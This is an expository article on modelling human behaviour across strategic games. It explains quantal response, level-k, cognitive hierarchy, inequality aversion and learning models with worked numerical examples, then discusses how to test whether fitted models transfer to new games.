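# Building models of human behaviour that hold across games, and why it is hard

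## What a general model of human behaviour would have to do

Behavioural game theory studies how people actually choose when each person's result also depends on what the others choose. Its main tools are models, which take a description of a situation and predict what people will do. Researchers have built many, mostly to explain one thing at a time, such as why people turn down unfair offers in bargaining. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, call the result a "menagerie of setting-specific theories". It is harder to build one model that covers many situations, including ones its builders did not have in mind.

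Suppose a researcher gives each of eight people $20 and lets them pass any part of it to a stranger. They pass 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. She fits a model to these numbers, then has to predict how much people will contribute in a different game, for which she has no data. In this game, three people have $5 each and can put any part of it into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. A contributor therefore gets back 50 cents of each dollar she puts in. The example is adapted from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025), where the experimenter triples the fund, so contributors get back every dollar they put in and contributing costs them nothing.

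Several rules fit the eight numbers about equally well but give different predictions for the fund. "Pass between 6 and 9 dollars" fits perfectly but can't be followed by someone who holds $5. "Pass 30 to 45 per cent of what you hold" predicts a contribution of $1.50 to $2.25. A rule on which people weigh their own money against other people's probably predicts more, because giving is now cheaper. Passing a dollar to the stranger costs a dollar, while putting a dollar in the fund costs 50 cents net and gives each of the other two people 50 cents. If a person gives because she dislikes ending up with more than others, her contribution depends on what she expects the other two to do. If she thinks they will contribute nothing, putting in $2 would leave her with $4 and them with $6 each, so she keeps her money. The eight numbers contain no information about her expectations, since the stranger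 in the first situation had nothing to decide.

### Games and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each player, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In the experiments discussed here, the payoffs are usually money. An action is a best response if no other action would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others do. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Players may also randomise, in which case the definition applies to their probabilities. Many games have more than one equilibrium, so even if people always played one, a researcher would often not know which to predict.

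A one-shot game is played once. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds. Initial play is what people choose the first time they play a game, before any feedback. Predicting it is a different problem from predicting someone's twenty-first choice, after she has seen twenty rounds of results and had a chance to learn.

Four games come up often in this literature, and *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) sets out the rules of all four.

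In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $20, and decides how much to pass to a recipient who has no say. The eight people above were playing it. A dictator who cares only about her own payoff keeps everything. The game is useful because only the dictator chooses, so what she expects of the recipient cannot affect the payoffs.

The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the $20 to a responder, who accepts or refuses. If he accepts an offer of $8, she keeps $12. If he refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. In a simultaneous version, the responder names the minimum he will accept while the proposer names her offer. This version has many equilibria, because neither player can gain by changing alone when the offer and the minimum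 are both $3, both $8 or both $15. An offer of $8 is harder to interpret than a dictator's gift of $8, because the proposer may be generous or may only fear a refusal.

In the *prisoner's dilemma* two players each cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, use for one of their comparisons, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

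| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is highest, followed in order by the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector.

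Suppose a prisoner's dilemma is repeated, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. The first player to defect gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Equilibrium theory does not resolve this ambiguity, which is the starting point of *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016), a model of play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

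The *public-goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players holds an endowment e and contributes some amount c to a common pool. Player i then earns

e − cᵢ + α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where α is what each player gets back for every dollar in the pool. The game is a dilemma when α lies between 1/n and 1. Below 1, each dollar a player contributes returns less than a dollar to her; above 1/n, it returns more than a dollar to the group as a whole. In the instructions that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, four players hold $20 each and α is 0.5. A player who puts in $12 when the group's total is $30 earns 8 + 15 = $23. If all four put in everything they earn $40 each, and if nobody puts in anything they keep their $20. A lone full contributor ends with $10 while the others have $30. The common fund of the opening case is a public-goods game with α = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Tripling the fund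 would raise α to exactly 1, the point at which the dilemma disappears.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, define a behavioural model as a mapping from a game's description, G, and a list of parameters, θ, to a probability for each action, Pr(a | G, θ). This definition fits most work in the field. The parameters are numbers the modeller estimates from data, such as how strongly people dislike earning less than others.

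This definition allows very simple models. "Forty per cent of people cooperate" is a behavioural model of the prisoner's dilemma with one parameter, and it may fit a particular experiment exactly. But it still predicts 40 per cent cooperation if the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 500, because it does not use G. A model meant only for one game, or a narrow set of games, is a *situation-specific model*. A *general model* is meant to predict behaviour in games that were not used to build it, so its predictions have to depend on how games differ.

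Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that one true set of parameter values exists and that it does not depend on the game G. If so, differences between games enter the model only through each game's description, and parameter estimates from old games also apply to new ones. If instead the best-fitting values vary with the game, a modeller can have a good formula and still make bad forecasts, because she cannot know which values to use for a new game.

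The modeller also has to choose what to include in the description of a game. Most formal models take only the payoff table as input. Capraro and colleagues discuss experiments that presented the prisoner's dilemma to some subjects as "the community game" and to others as "the Wall Street game". A model's predictions for the two versions can differ only if its inputs include the wording, because the payoffs are the same.

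A general model should output a probability for each action rather than a single best guess. Suppose six people out of ten cooperate, and one model puts the probability of cooperation at 0.6 while another puts it at 0.99. Both models predict that cooperation is more likely, which is correct for six people and wrong for four. But the first model assigns these ten choices a probability more than 100,000 times as high as the second does. For this reason, Wright and Leyton-Brown score models by the probability they assign to the choices people actually made.

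### Four kinds of new case

*Transfer* means using a model fitted to data from one setting to predict behaviour in another. It differs from the routine statistical check of fitting a model to part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest, because in that check both parts come from the same source. The rule "pass between 6 and 9 dollars" would succeed in this check however one divided the eight dictators. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) separates such out-of-sample testing from out-of-domain generalisation, where the new data follow a different distribution. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) lets a domain be a particular pool of subjects or a particular class of problems, which suggests that a setting can be new in more than one way. For games, it helps to distinguish four such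 ways.

A general model may have to predict how new people will play the same game. For example, students in one city might have played the $20 dictator game, and pensioners in another might play it next. The payoffs are the same, so any difference in behaviour has to come from the people. A model can capture that difference only if its parameters can vary between populations and the modeller knows something about the new population.

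A new case may instead change the payoffs or rules within the same *game family*, a set of games with one basic structure. Examples are a $5 dictator game and a public-goods game with six players and α = 0.3. The subjects could be the same people. The model has to predict how choices change with these numbers, such as whether giving grows in proportion to the sum or stays at a fixed amount.

The opening case involves a move to a new family of games. Manning and Horton describe the step from $20 to $5 as a shift in the values of the inputs, and the step from a dictator game to a public-goods game as a shift in structure, where the inputs themselves are different. Parameters estimated in one family may have no obvious counterpart in another, and motives or beliefs that made no difference before can decide the outcome. I would not rely too heavily on the distinction between families, though.

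A public-goods game with two players who must contribute everything or nothing is a prisoner's dilemma. With an endowment of $4 and α = 0.75, a player gets $7 for keeping the money while the other contributes, $6 if both contribute, $4 if neither does, and $3 for contributing alone, which is the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. Whether moving from one game to the other counts as a change of family or only a change of rules therefore depends partly on how the modeller describes them.

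The partner may also change from a person to a machine while the payoff table stays the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats it as a recurrent finding that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, so a model of play between people might fail here. A person who dislikes earning more than her partner has to decide whether a program's earnings count. She also has to guess what the program will do, with little experience to go on. A model cannot represent either problem if its description of the game leaves out who the partner is.

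Real applications tend to combine these changes. Going from the eight dictators to the common fund changes the family, the stakes and the number of other people involved, and very likely the subjects, so the researcher could not tell from a single bad prediction which change had caused it.

### Predicting a population and predicting a person

Suppose that 55 out of 100 people give away half the money in a dictator game and 45 give nothing. The average gift is 27.5 per cent, an amount that nobody gave. A model that always gives half matches the most common choice but is wrong about 45 people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) scores a model by drawing one answer from it and one from the human data, and measuring how often the model's answer is the more common one among humans. In this example the model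 would score 45 per cent, while a randomly drawn human compared with another in the same way would score only about 25 per cent. The model scores as more typical than people are because it has none of their variety, so the paper also measures the distance between the distributions of model and human answers.

A model can match the whole distribution of choices in every game without predicting what any one person will do. Suppose the same hundred people play a public-goods game in which 55 contribute everything and 45 contribute nothing. The 55 contributors could be the same 55 people who gave in the first game, or they could include all 45 who kept their money. Each game's distribution is the same in either case, so a model can reproduce both distributions without representing who does what. Jackson and colleagues treat matching populations and matching individuals as separate tasks. They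 choose a new mixture of types for each game to match a population, but to match an individual they have to find one type that fits that person's choices in every game she played.

Whether a user needs to predict the distribution of behaviour or one person's behaviour depends on the job. An official who designs a fund for ten thousand contributors can work with the distribution, but someone facing a single partner needs to know about that partner, and the distribution gives only a first guess.

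### Why cooperation raises the demand

The designers of a machine that has to cooperate with people cannot list in advance all the games it will meet. Crandall and colleagues say such a machine should work across different scenarios, adapt to partners it knows nothing about, learn within a few rounds, and communicate in terms people understand.

The initial guess about a partner matters more when there are few rounds. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma above is one of two types: a reciprocator, who cooperates until the machine defects and defects from then on, or someone who always defects. The machine can defect throughout, or it can open with cooperation and continue only if the partner cooperates. Over ten rounds, opening with cooperation gains 16 points against a reciprocator (30 instead of 14) and loses 1 point against a defector, so it is the better choice whenever the chance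 of a reciprocator is above 1 in 17. Over three rounds, the gain against a reciprocator falls to 2 points, and the chance of meeting one has to be above 1 in 3. Almost any sensible guess about people therefore leads to the right opening move over ten rounds, but over three, a machine that puts the share of reciprocators at 20 per cent when it is really 50 will defect when it should cooperate.

A machine that plays against people may never find out that its forecast was wrong. An outside observer who makes a bad forecast can correct it after seeing what people do. But if a machine expects defection and therefore defects, a reciprocator will defect from the second round onwards, just as someone who was never going to cooperate would.

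## Choosing a model and fitting it to one game

A machine's first guess about a new partner usually comes from a model fitted to earlier games. To fit the model, an analyst has to make assumptions about what people want, what they expect others to do and how they make mistakes. Each standard model supplies only some of these assumptions and leaves the rest to the analyst, so researchers often combine models.

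### Noisy choice

People sometimes choose the worse of two actions, and they do so less often when the mistake costs more. Logit quantal response puts this into one formula. If u(a) is the utility a person expects from action a, she chooses it with probability

Pr(a) = exp[λ·u(a)] / Σ exp[λ·u(b)]

where the sum runs over all her available actions b. The parameter λ is the *precision*. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows her choices approach a best response. With two actions, one of them worth d more than the other, the formula reduces to

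Pr(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp[−λ·d])

which is the form that Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, use for two-action games.

Suppose one action is worth 2 more than the other and 73 people out of 100 choose it. The odds of choosing it are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the formula sets these odds equal to exp[2λ]. So λ is half the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 0.5. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the difference to 20, and the same λ then predicts that only about one person in 22,000 will choose the worse action.

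How to treat this prediction depends on where the factor of ten came from. If the experimenter only switched from counting dollars to counting ten-cent pieces, the game has not changed and the analyst should have divided λ by ten. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show that rescaling all payoffs changes the λ that goes with each pattern of behaviour, but not which patterns the model can produce. For this reason Wright and Leyton-Brown converted the payoffs in all their data sets to expected cents. If the subjects play for ten times as much money, 99.995 per cent is a claim about how people respond to stakes, which data from a single game can't test.

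### Maximum likelihood

The step from 73 per cent to λ = 0.5 is a small case of maximum-likelihood estimation. The analyst takes a candidate value of the parameter, computes the probability that the model gives to the whole data set, and keeps the value for which this probability is highest. With 73 people on one side and 27 on the other, the quantity to maximise is

log L(λ) = 73·log p(λ) + 27·log(1 − p(λ))

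where p(λ) is the predicted share for the better action. Analysts use the logarithm because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to handle reliably. The log-likelihood is −58.3 at λ = 0.5, −66.7 at λ = 1 and −69.3 at λ = 0, so the data are about 4,300 times as probable under a precision of 0.5 as under a precision of 1. A hundred choices still leave a good deal of room. The 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from roughly 64 to 82 per cent, which corresponds to a λ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.75.

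If a model gives an action probability zero and even one person chooses it, the likelihood, which is a product of probabilities, is zero. In 82 per cent of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that a subject had chosen. Analysts therefore add errors to such models. The simplest way is to assume that people pick at random with some probability ε, however much payoff they lose by it. Logit errors instead become rarer as the loss grows. Zhu and colleagues fit their models by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed shares, which stays finite even when a prediction is completely wrong.

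### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the utility of a player's action depends on what the others do, so the formula also needs the player's beliefs about what they will do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that everyone responds noisily and expects the others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are the logit response to everyone else's.

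In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating against a partner who cooperates with probability p. At a precision λ of 0.5, a player who expects her partner to cooperate half the time cooperates 32 per cent of the time. If she instead expects her partner to cooperate 32 per cent of the time, she cooperates 34 per cent of the time. Repeating this step brings the rate to 33.9 per cent, which is the equilibrium. At a precision of 2 the equilibrium is 10 per cent, and as λ grows without limit it falls to zero, the Nash prediction.

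The model is attractive mainly because an analyst can apply the same one-parameter rule to any payoff table. Its predictions also respond to payoff changes that leave the Nash equilibrium unchanged. For example, if the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 6, predicted cooperation at λ = 0.5 falls from 34 to 31 per cent.

But the rule assumes that people are right, on average, about what others will do, and they have little basis for predicting this the first time they play. It also treats all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as error. Since defecting always pays more, the logit model can't predict more than 50 per cent cooperation. If 60 per cent of subjects cooperate, the best-fitting precision is zero, which means the model predicts that they choose between cooperating and defecting at random, with equal probability.

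This limit comes from the logit form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can rationalise any behaviour in any game of this kind if no particular distribution of errors is assumed. A good fit is therefore evidence about the equilibrium idea only when combined with the analyst's assumption about errors.

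Fitting it requires two more choices. The first is which equilibrium to use, because some games have several quantal response equilibria at the same λ. Analysts usually start at λ = 0, where everyone picks at random, and follow the solution as λ rises. The second is how to handle beliefs. Analysts can solve for the equilibrium at each λ, which is slow in large games, or they can skip that step by computing each action's payoff from the frequencies observed in the data and then fitting λ as if each player faced an ordinary decision. If people play an equilibrium of this type, the observed frequencies are a sensible estimate of their beliefs. But Bland and Turocy find that the shortcut gives systematically different results on the same data, especially in games whose equilibria involve randomising, where it can mislead analysts about how well the full model fits.

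### Level-k reasoning and the 11–20 game

Level-k models drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player plays the best response to level-0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level-1, and so on. The parameters are the shares of people at each level, usually plus an error rate.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game that makes the steps easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. A player who expects 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39, and a player who expects 19 should ask for 18. The first step is also 19 if level-0 picks at random, because every request below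 20 then has a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus. That chance adds 2 shekels on average, so asking for 19 pays an average of 21.

The subjects were economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the "costless" version, 20 pays 20 and every other number pays 17 plus any bonus, so going down another step costs nothing. The table gives the percentage who chose each number.

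| | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (basic and cycle) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Basic version, 108 people | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle version, 72 people | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless version, 53 people | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In the basic version, 74 per cent of players asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 per cent in equilibrium. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, most of these players, including 77 per cent of those who asked for 17, described a chain of "they will ask for 20, so they will ask for 19". Hardly anyone described a fourth step.

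The best-fitting mixture has 5 per cent of people at level 0, 13 per cent at level 1, 39 per cent at level 2 and 43 per cent at level 3, with an error rate of 32 per cent. It predicts that 32 per cent of people ask for 17 (0.68 × 43 + 0.32 × 10), which matches the data. The error rate is high because 20 per cent of people asked for 16 or less. Errors are spread evenly over ten numbers, and only six of those are 16 or less, so about a third of all choices have to count as errors to produce that 20 per cent.

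Quantal response explains some of the same data. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, point out that, given the other participants' choices, asking for 17, 18 or 19 earned 23, 20.4 and 20.2 shekels on average, all more than the safe 20. But asking for 16 earned 22.4, and only 6 per cent did so, while 30 per cent asked for 18. A limit on the number of steps explains that gap better than quantal response, whose cost-sensitive errors around correct beliefs do not account for it.

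The shares of the levels are much less stable than the limit. The share asking for 19 went from 12 per cent in the first version to 47 and 40 per cent in the other two, even though each level's prescribed choice is the same in all three. Arad and Rubinstein attribute this to the changes drawing attention to 20, so that more people expected others to ask for 20 and stopped after one step. A lower request also may not mean more thought. In Lindner and Sutter (2013), *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, choices moved closer to equilibrium under time pressure, perhaps by coincidence. Equilibrium play involves more low requests, which are classed as high levels in the model, but hurried people had less time to reason their way to them.

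The model's predictions for every higher level depend on what level-0 does, and outside specially designed games the analyst has to decide that. Goeree and colleagues show how much this decision can matter. They put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and paid the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. In the original order the game is unchanged. In their most extreme order, the boxes run from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the far right. If level-0 chooses 20, then level-1 chooses the 11 beside it, and only a level-9 player chooses 19. If level-0 picks at random, level-1 chooses 19, because every box except the last has the same chance of the bonus and 19 is the largest amount among them. A substantial fraction of subjects chose 19, and the model would put them at level 9 under the first assumption but level 1 under the second.

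Assuming that level-0 players choose at random requires no judgement from the analyst, but it ignores features of the game that obviously attract people. Tailoring level-0 behaviour to the game can improve the fit, but Goeree and colleagues compare this to "doing theory with a dummy variable" when there is no rule for deriving the behaviour from the game.

### Cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k

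A level-3 player in the model above believes that everyone else is at level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), she believes that the others are spread over all the levels below hers, in the right proportions. The Poisson version also replaces the separate shares with a single parameter τ, the average number of steps:

share at level m = e^(−τ) · τ^m / m!

For the basic 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein estimate τ at 2.36. A level-3 player then expects 16 per cent of the others to be at level 0, 38 per cent at level 1 and 45 per cent at level 2, so she asks for 17. A level-4 player also asks for 17, and higher levels ask for 16 because they expect so many of the others to ask for 17. The model therefore predicts that about a third of people ask for 17 and more than a fifth ask for 19. In the experiment, 32 per cent asked for 17 but only 12 per cent asked for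 19.

The model needs considerably fewer parameters, and players' beliefs are more reasonable than in level-k because they take account of everyone who thinks less far ahead than they do. But each player still believes that nobody thinks as far ahead as she does. The model also assumes that the shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, even if the real shares don't, and the analyst still has to specify how level-0 players behave.

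Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, combines limited steps with cost-sensitive errors. As Wright and Leyton-Brown set it out, people at level 0 choose at random, and the other two levels give logit responses:

- Level 1 responds to level 0 with precision λ₁.
- Level 2 responds with precision λ₂ to what it believes level 1 does, and the precision it attributes to level 1 can differ from λ₁.

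The shares of people at levels 1 and 2 bring the total to five parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, with every precision set to 0.5, level 1 cooperates 32 per cent of the time and level 2 34 per cent. If 20 per cent of people are at level 0, 50 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, the model predicts 36 per cent cooperation.

The argument for combining the two ideas is that they describe different failings. A person may think only one step ahead and still avoid serious mistakes, or think two steps ahead and make one. The combination also predicted best overall when Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten data sets. But data from a single game cannot determine its five parameters. Many other values would also produce 36 per cent, and a researcher who saw only that number could not choose between them.

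### Inequality aversion

All the calculations so far treat utility as money. In that case no amount of reasoning or noise explains why a responder would regularly turn down 2 dollars out of 10 and take nothing. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. For player i among n players with money payoffs x,

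Uᵢ = xᵢ − envy/(n−1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − guilt/(n−1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players j. The envy parameter multiplies the average amount by which others are ahead of her, and guilt multiplies the average amount by which she is ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is no larger than envy and lies between 0 and 1. At a guilt of 1, a person would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead.

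Take a responder with an envy of 0.5 in an ultimatum game over 10 dollars. An offer of s leaves the proposer with 10 − s, so he is behind by 10 − 2s, and accepting gives him a utility of

s − 0.5 × (10 − 2s) = 2s − 5

Refusing gives both players nothing and a utility of zero, so the responder rejects any offer below 2.50 dollars. In general, the lowest share a responder accepts is envy/(1 + 2·envy). This share rises from a fifth at an envy of one third to four ninths at an envy of 4, and it never reaches one half. A responder who refuses 2 dollars but accepts 3 therefore has an envy between 0.33 and 0.75.

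These refusals contain no information about guilt, since the responder is never ahead at offers below half. The public-goods game depends on it. Suppose the others all contribute the same amount and a player considers contributing one dollar less than they do. She saves the dollar and loses α, her return from the pool, so she gains 1 − α. The smaller pool costs everyone the same, which leaves her exactly one dollar ahead of each of the others, and this costs her an amount equal to her guilt. She matches their contributions only if

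guilt ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.5 she needs a guilt of at least 0.5, and with α = 0.3 she needs 0.7.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the others contribute. If they free-ride, envy gives the player another reason not to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that in a group of four with α = 0.5, one player whose guilt is too low makes zero contributions the only equilibrium. The analyst therefore needs to model what the player expects others to do, as well as her utility function.

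The same function also fits some cases where people look completely selfish. In a market experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, and within about six rounds the responder was getting everything. Inequality-averse proposers would also raise their offers, because none of them can prevent an unequal result by holding back, and each would rather be the one who makes the deal.

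The function is too crude in other places. A dictator who passes a dollar loses a dollar and narrows her lead by two, so she gains if her guilt is above 0.5 and loses if it is below. The linear version therefore predicts that dictators give half or nothing. It can fit the eight people who passed 6 to 9 dollars out of 20 only by supposing that each had a guilt of exactly 0.5 and did not care how much she gave. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that dictator experiments suggest a curved version for many people. Their model also leaves out intentions, so it predicts that a responder reacts the same way to a stingy offer and to an unlucky draw with the same payoffs.

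The analyst also has to decide whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt use all the players in the experiment, which seems reasonable for strangers who arrive as equals, but they say that the right group is an empirical question. Suppose the proposer offers 2 dollars out of 10 to a responder with an envy of 0.5 and a guilt of 0.25. If the responder compares himself only with the proposer, accepting is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so he refuses. Adding a third participant who earns nothing either way doesn't change the two bargainers' payoffs. But if the responder compares himself with her too, his average shortfall is 3 dollars and his average lead is 1 dollar, so accepting is worth 2 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and he takes the money.

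Inequality aversion describes what people want, so it can replace money as the payoff in any of the earlier models. With a precision of 0.5, the responder who compares himself only with the proposer accepts 38 per cent of 2-dollar offers and 62 per cent of 3-dollar offers. This fits the gradual rise in acceptance found in experiments better than a sharp cut-off at 2.50 dollars does.

### Learning over repeated rounds

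None of these rules changes with experience, so a repeated game needs something more. Experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho proposed in 1999, is a widely used learning rule. Each action j has an attraction A, a running score that the player updates after every round t:

N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = [φ·N(t−1)·Aⱼ(t−1) + wⱼ·πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

Here πⱼ(t) is what action j earned, or would have earned, given what the other players did in that round. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the action she took and δ for the rest. N measures how much experience she has, and φ and ρ determine how fast old attractions and old experience fade. She then chooses by the logit formula, with attractions in place of utilities.

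The parameter δ measures how much people learn from the payoffs of actions they did not choose. Suppose both actions in the prisoner's dilemma start with an attraction of 2, N starts at 1, φ and ρ are both 0.9, and the precision is 0.5. A player cooperates and her partner defects, so she earns 0 and would have earned 1 by defecting. If δ is 0, both attractions fall equally and she is still 50 per cent likely to cooperate in the next round. This probability falls to 47 per cent if δ is 0.5 and to 43 per cent if δ is 1. When δ is 0, the rule is a form of reinforcement learning, in which only rewards received matter. When δ is 1 and φ and ρ are equal, it is equivalent to forming beliefs from the others' past choices and responding to those beliefs.

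A major strength of the formula is that it includes two old theories of learning as special cases, so fitting it to data can show how far people lean towards either. But the analyst has to supply the starting attractions, which determine initial play, so the formula can't predict the first round of a new game without one of the earlier models. It also uses only past play, so it can't represent a player who cooperates now because she expects her partner to return the favour later, and a cooperative machine should be able to recognise such a player.

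### Models that fit equally well

When a model has several types of people, the analyst must also assume either that each person keeps one type across choices or that their type is drawn afresh for each choice. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. The probability that a person chooses A twice is 50 per cent if people keep their type and 25 per cent if it is redrawn. Goeree and colleagues assume that people keep their type, so they multiply the probabilities of all of a person's choices at each level before averaging over the levels. With only one choice per person, the two assumptions would give the same likelihood.

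Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to 216 choices by 72 people in the original 11–20 game. Quantal response equilibrium reached a log-likelihood of −386.3, and a level-k model in which level-0 asks for 20 and errors are uniform reached −386.8, compared with −497 for random guessing. The two models therefore fitted the original game about equally well. Keeping the fitted parameters, Goeree and colleagues then predicted choices in five games that differed only in the order or size of the amounts and the size of the bonus. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the exact observed frequencies score 100, quantal response equilibrium scored 79 and the level-k model scored 17. Giving the same level-k model cost-sensitive errors raised its score to 60.

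## Testing whether a fitted model transfers

Goeree and colleagues tested their models on close variants of the 11–20 game, so a score of 79 there is weak evidence of how well a model would predict play in a public-goods game. The value of a transfer test depends on the games chosen and on what the errors are compared with, and the analyst should settle both before seeing any results.

### Choosing the games and holding some out

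The analyst starts by deciding which population of games the model is for, because its score is an average over games and depends on which ones are included. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) tested a level-1 model with risk-averse players on games with three actions per player. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the model correctly predicted the most common action 89 per cent of the time. They then trained an algorithm to predict where the model would fail, used it to select 200 more games, and found that the model did poorly in them. The random games were also strategically simpler than those experimenters design, so the 89 per cent figure probably overstates the model's accuracy.

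Next she has to hold out whole games for testing. Suppose she has 100 games with 40 choices in each. If she instead held out a random tenth of the 4,000 choices, about 36 choices from every game would stay in the training data. A table of each game's observed frequencies would then predict the missing choices well without any theory of behaviour, but it would have no entry for a 101st game. Fudenberg and Liang divide 86 laboratory games into ten groups, fit on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every group.

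Splitting the data by game tests a model on new games from the same six papers, since games from one paper can end up on both sides of the split. Testing it on a new family of games requires leaving out the entire family, for example by fitting on everything except public-goods games. Külpmann and Kuzmics, whose work Andrews and colleagues review, fitted models to games with two actions per player and predicted games with three. If the model is also meant to work for new people, the test games need players who weren't in the fitting data.

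Anything the analyst chooses by looking at data counts as fitting, including the level-0 rule or the decision to add envy to the utility function, so she can't use the held-out games to make these choices. Careful tuning on the training data may not improve transfer. When Andrews and colleagues tuned their algorithms by cross-validation within the training data, the algorithms transferred worse than with the default settings.

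### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model predicts that 46 per cent of people will choose an action that 50 per cent choose, and that 1 per cent will choose an action that 5 per cent choose. Both predictions are off by four percentage points, so both have a squared error of 0.0016. But the second error lowers the log-likelihood about thirteen times as much, because the model gave that action almost no probability. Likelihood is the better score for a user who needs to be ready for rare behaviour, but if the rare choices are mostly slips, squared error penalises a model less for missing them. Fudenberg and Liang only check whether a model predicts the most common action, which is simpler but does not account for how common that action was.

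These scores mean little unless we know how predictable the outcome is. An accuracy of 55 per cent would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise but terrible for predicting the position of a planet.

### Completeness

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues use this contrast to argue for comparing a model's error with that of a naive rule, usually random guessing, and with the lowest error possible from the same inputs.

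completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − error of best predictor)

If guessing has an error of 0.040, the model 0.016 and the best predictor 0.010, the model removes 0.024 of the 0.030 that can be removed, so its completeness is 80 per cent. A better formula could remove another 0.006. To get below 0.010, the analyst needs more inputs, such as the wording of the instructions. Some of the 0.010 may be sampling noise. With 40 people in a game and a true share of one half, the observed share differs from the true one by a squared error of 0.00625 on average, so even a model that predicted the true share exactly would have that much error on average.

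Measuring completeness can change which model appears to need improvement. In experiments where people valued lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, was 95 per cent complete despite a mean squared error of 67. For a task in which people tried to produce random sequences, the best model the researchers tested was only 24 per cent complete.

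They estimate the best predictor with a lookup table, which predicts for each game whatever people in the training data did in that game. The table needs data on many choices per game. With too few, its predictions are noisy, its error is too high, and the model looks more complete than it is. If the true minimum error in the example were 0.004, the same model would be 67 per cent complete.

The lookup table also can't predict choices in games that were not used to build it. For a test on held-out games, the analyst can build the table from some of the choices in those games and score it on the rest, while fitting the model to none of them. Completeness can then be negative, which means that the model predicts worse than guessing. For example, if a model has an error of 0.050 in a new family of games, where guessing has an error of 0.040 and the best predictor 0.010, its completeness is −33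 per cent.

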